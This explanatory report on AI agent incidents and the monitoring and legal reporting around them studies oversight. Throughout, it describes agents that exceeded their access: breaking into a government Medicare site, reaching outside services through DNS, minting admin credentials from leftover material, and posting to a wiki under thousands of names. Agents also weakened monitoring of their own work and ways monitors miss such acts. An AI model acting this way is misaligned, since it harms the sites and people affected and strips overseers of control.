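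OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small number of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. It reports, without giving figures, that the safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour than before and that everything they missed was of low severity. As with its claim about the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI was testing safeguards on the kind of failure it had used to develop them. Its judgement of severity is also questionable, because one act the monitor missed was a command to shut down every program the model had permission to stop, which did no damage only because it timed out.

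A user who makes the decision has a reason to treat the alert as false, because they are waiting for the work. Managers at Wells Fargo had a similar conflict of interest.

OpenAI also reported no serious evasion of safeguards since it had restored access several weeks earlier. When it published this on 20 July, its staff were tracing the Hugging Face attack to other OpenAI agents, which had been running in tests that the company's monitors did not cover.

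Chetan Arora, a cybersecurity researcher at Monash University, argues in an interview with The Indian Express that a monitor should treat a refusal followed by another attempt as a red flag. The agent on the Medicare site had done this. But agents meet refusals constantly, and users want them to persist when a link is dead or a page won't load, so a workable rule would have to distinguish these failures from denials of access.

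### Groups of agents and ordinary tools

A monitor that reads every session in full can still miss what a group of agents is doing. The agents on the German wiki posted under more than 3,700 names, averaging fewer than five posts per name. In any one session, an agent might have edited a web page only a few times. When a moderator began deleting pages in alphabetical order, one agent created a backup page whose name started with ZZZ.

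Agents can also use what earlier agents leave behind, without exchanging messages. Axios reports that during the July tests an OpenAI model found credential-signing material left by earlier agents and used it to create a new administrator credential. Someone reading only that session's log would not learn how the material got there.

Several agents in the Hugging Face attack wrote in their reasoning that what they were doing was probably unauthorised, so Arora goes too far in claiming that none of them looked suspicious individually. But he is right that reading sessions one by one would not have shown the scale of the attack.

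The remedy is to compare sessions with each other. For example, counting the addresses that agents contact would reveal if hundreds of them suddenly started visiting a wiki that people edit twice a year. The count would also flag harmless activity, because agents working on the same question often consult the same statistics office. Counting only sessions in which agents write to a site, or giving more weight to sites that few others visit, would help reduce these false alarms. When agents from two companies deal with each other, neither company has the whole record, and Arora thinks good tools for monitoring such exchanges do not yet exist.

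The wiki agents were using a browser, which they probably had permission to use. Fortune describes another case at Vanderbilt University, which publishes statistics about visits to its website. Agents requested one page of campus news tens of thousands of times, and these requests put their queries about FBI crime data, along with one user's access key, into a log that anyone could read. Loading a news page is normally harmless, and a list of permitted tools would have allowed every request.

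Recognising misuse of a permitted tool requires knowing what the tool is for. Arora argues that a monitoring system can only be as good as the boundary it checks against, and that many organisations use agents without writing down what those agents may do. Written instructions can also conflict, as they did in the NanoGPT case. The model had a document with instructions to post its results publicly, although OpenAI's own rule should have taken priority.

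Monitoring can also fail after an agent has crossed a clear boundary. METR describes a monitor that reviews each action before it takes effect, and lists four ways it can fail: the action may fall outside the monitor's criteria, never reach the monitor, be missed by it, or be wrongly cleared by a human reviewer.

The incident of 20 September involved another kind of failure, a slow response to a correct alert. An OpenAI agent in training was trying to identify the author of a blog post. It reached a public chatbot through DNS, the system that translates website names into numerical addresses, which the company's network restrictions had not fully blocked. The monitor flagged this after about 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. According to Mediafax, the run still continued for about two and a half hours. OpenAI's new 30-minute rule for pausing runs covers only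 the most severe alerts, so either this alert was rated lower or the rule did not work.

OpenAI then found other cases in which agents had reached outside services in the same way, and its monitoring had underrated the severity of some of them. It had sometimes treated an agent's failure to get the information it wanted as a sign that the agent had not got out, even though the agent's requests had reached the outside service.

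According to *Agents turned off alerts, weakened system that flags AI misbehavior* (Ghaffary, 2026), OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that agents working on two internal coding tasks had weakened the monitoring of their own work.

### Who must be told

New laws on AI incidents would probably not have obliged OpenAI to tell anyone about the break-in at Services Australia.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. An incident is serious if it leads to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. Taking aggregate statistics does not obviously fit any of these. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models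 that a company uses for research before putting them on the market, and the Medicare agent ran on an experimental model that OpenAI did not intend to release.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (2025) gives developers 15 days after discovery to report a *critical safety incident* to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The term covers:

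- theft of or tampering with a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), or loss of control of a model, if someone dies or suffers injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines by more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage
- a model that deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to bring this out, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

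The last of these requires no injury, so it could apply to some incidents that developers have found in their own logs. It would be hard to apply to the Medicare case, in which the agent got around a government website's restrictions and did no physical harm.

New York's RAISE Act will require reports within 72 hours, but it does not take effect until 1 January 2027.

| Rule or promise | Status in October 2026 | What outsiders can see |
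|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Reporting duty since August 2025; enforcement powers since August 2026 | The AI Office receives incident reports and can demand access to a model in order to evaluate it |
| California's act | In force since January 2026 | The state receives incident reports; the public sees developers' safety frameworks and, from 2027, an anonymised yearly summary of incidents |
| New York's RAISE Act | Not yet in force | The state will receive incident reports |
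| White House accord | Signed 29 September 2026; voluntary | Whatever the company's outside auditor may examine and publish |
| Embedded evaluators | Promised by Anthropic and OpenAI in September 2026; voluntary | Whatever the company agrees to show them |

California's 15-day deadline starts at discovery, so it can shorten only the delay after that point. If it had applied to the Medicare case, the report would have been due on 26 August, 15 days before OpenAI wrote to the Australian government, but the 54 days before discovery would have been the same. A developer that never searches its old logs will have little to report under such a rule. The reports also go to regulators, who may or may not pass them on to the organisation whose computers the agent entered.

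Employees may be able to tell outsiders things that no log contains, such as why a company waited a month before writing to a victim. California's act protects staff whose work includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, and requires large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel. An engineer who comes across a suspicious log while doing other work may have to rely on more general protections. General whistleblower laws in New York and Illinois cover reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, but an agent taking some statistics would be hard to describe as such a danger. Since August 2026, the EU's whistleblower rules have protected people who report breaches of the AI Act.

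Neither the EU's act nor California's requires developers to let an independent auditor read their agents' logs every year. The European Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model and can demand access for them, but it has to decide to do so first.

Developers have promised more than these two laws require. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord at the White House on 29 September that provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) describes it as self-policing, and no court can enforce it. Earlier that month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies. Anthropic committed to this, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would too, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse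 Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). OpenAI has also promised a framework for reporting misaligned behaviour, after admitting it had kept quiet about the wiki.

How useful auditors and evaluators are will depend on who chooses and pays them, as the experiment with factory auditors in Gujarat showed, and on which logs they can read. An auditor who comes once a year could arrive many months after a break-in, while an evaluator who works in the building and can search the logs at any time might find it within days. But the Medicare agent was running on an experimental model during training and testing, so an evaluator who could read only the logs of released products would not have seen what the agent did.
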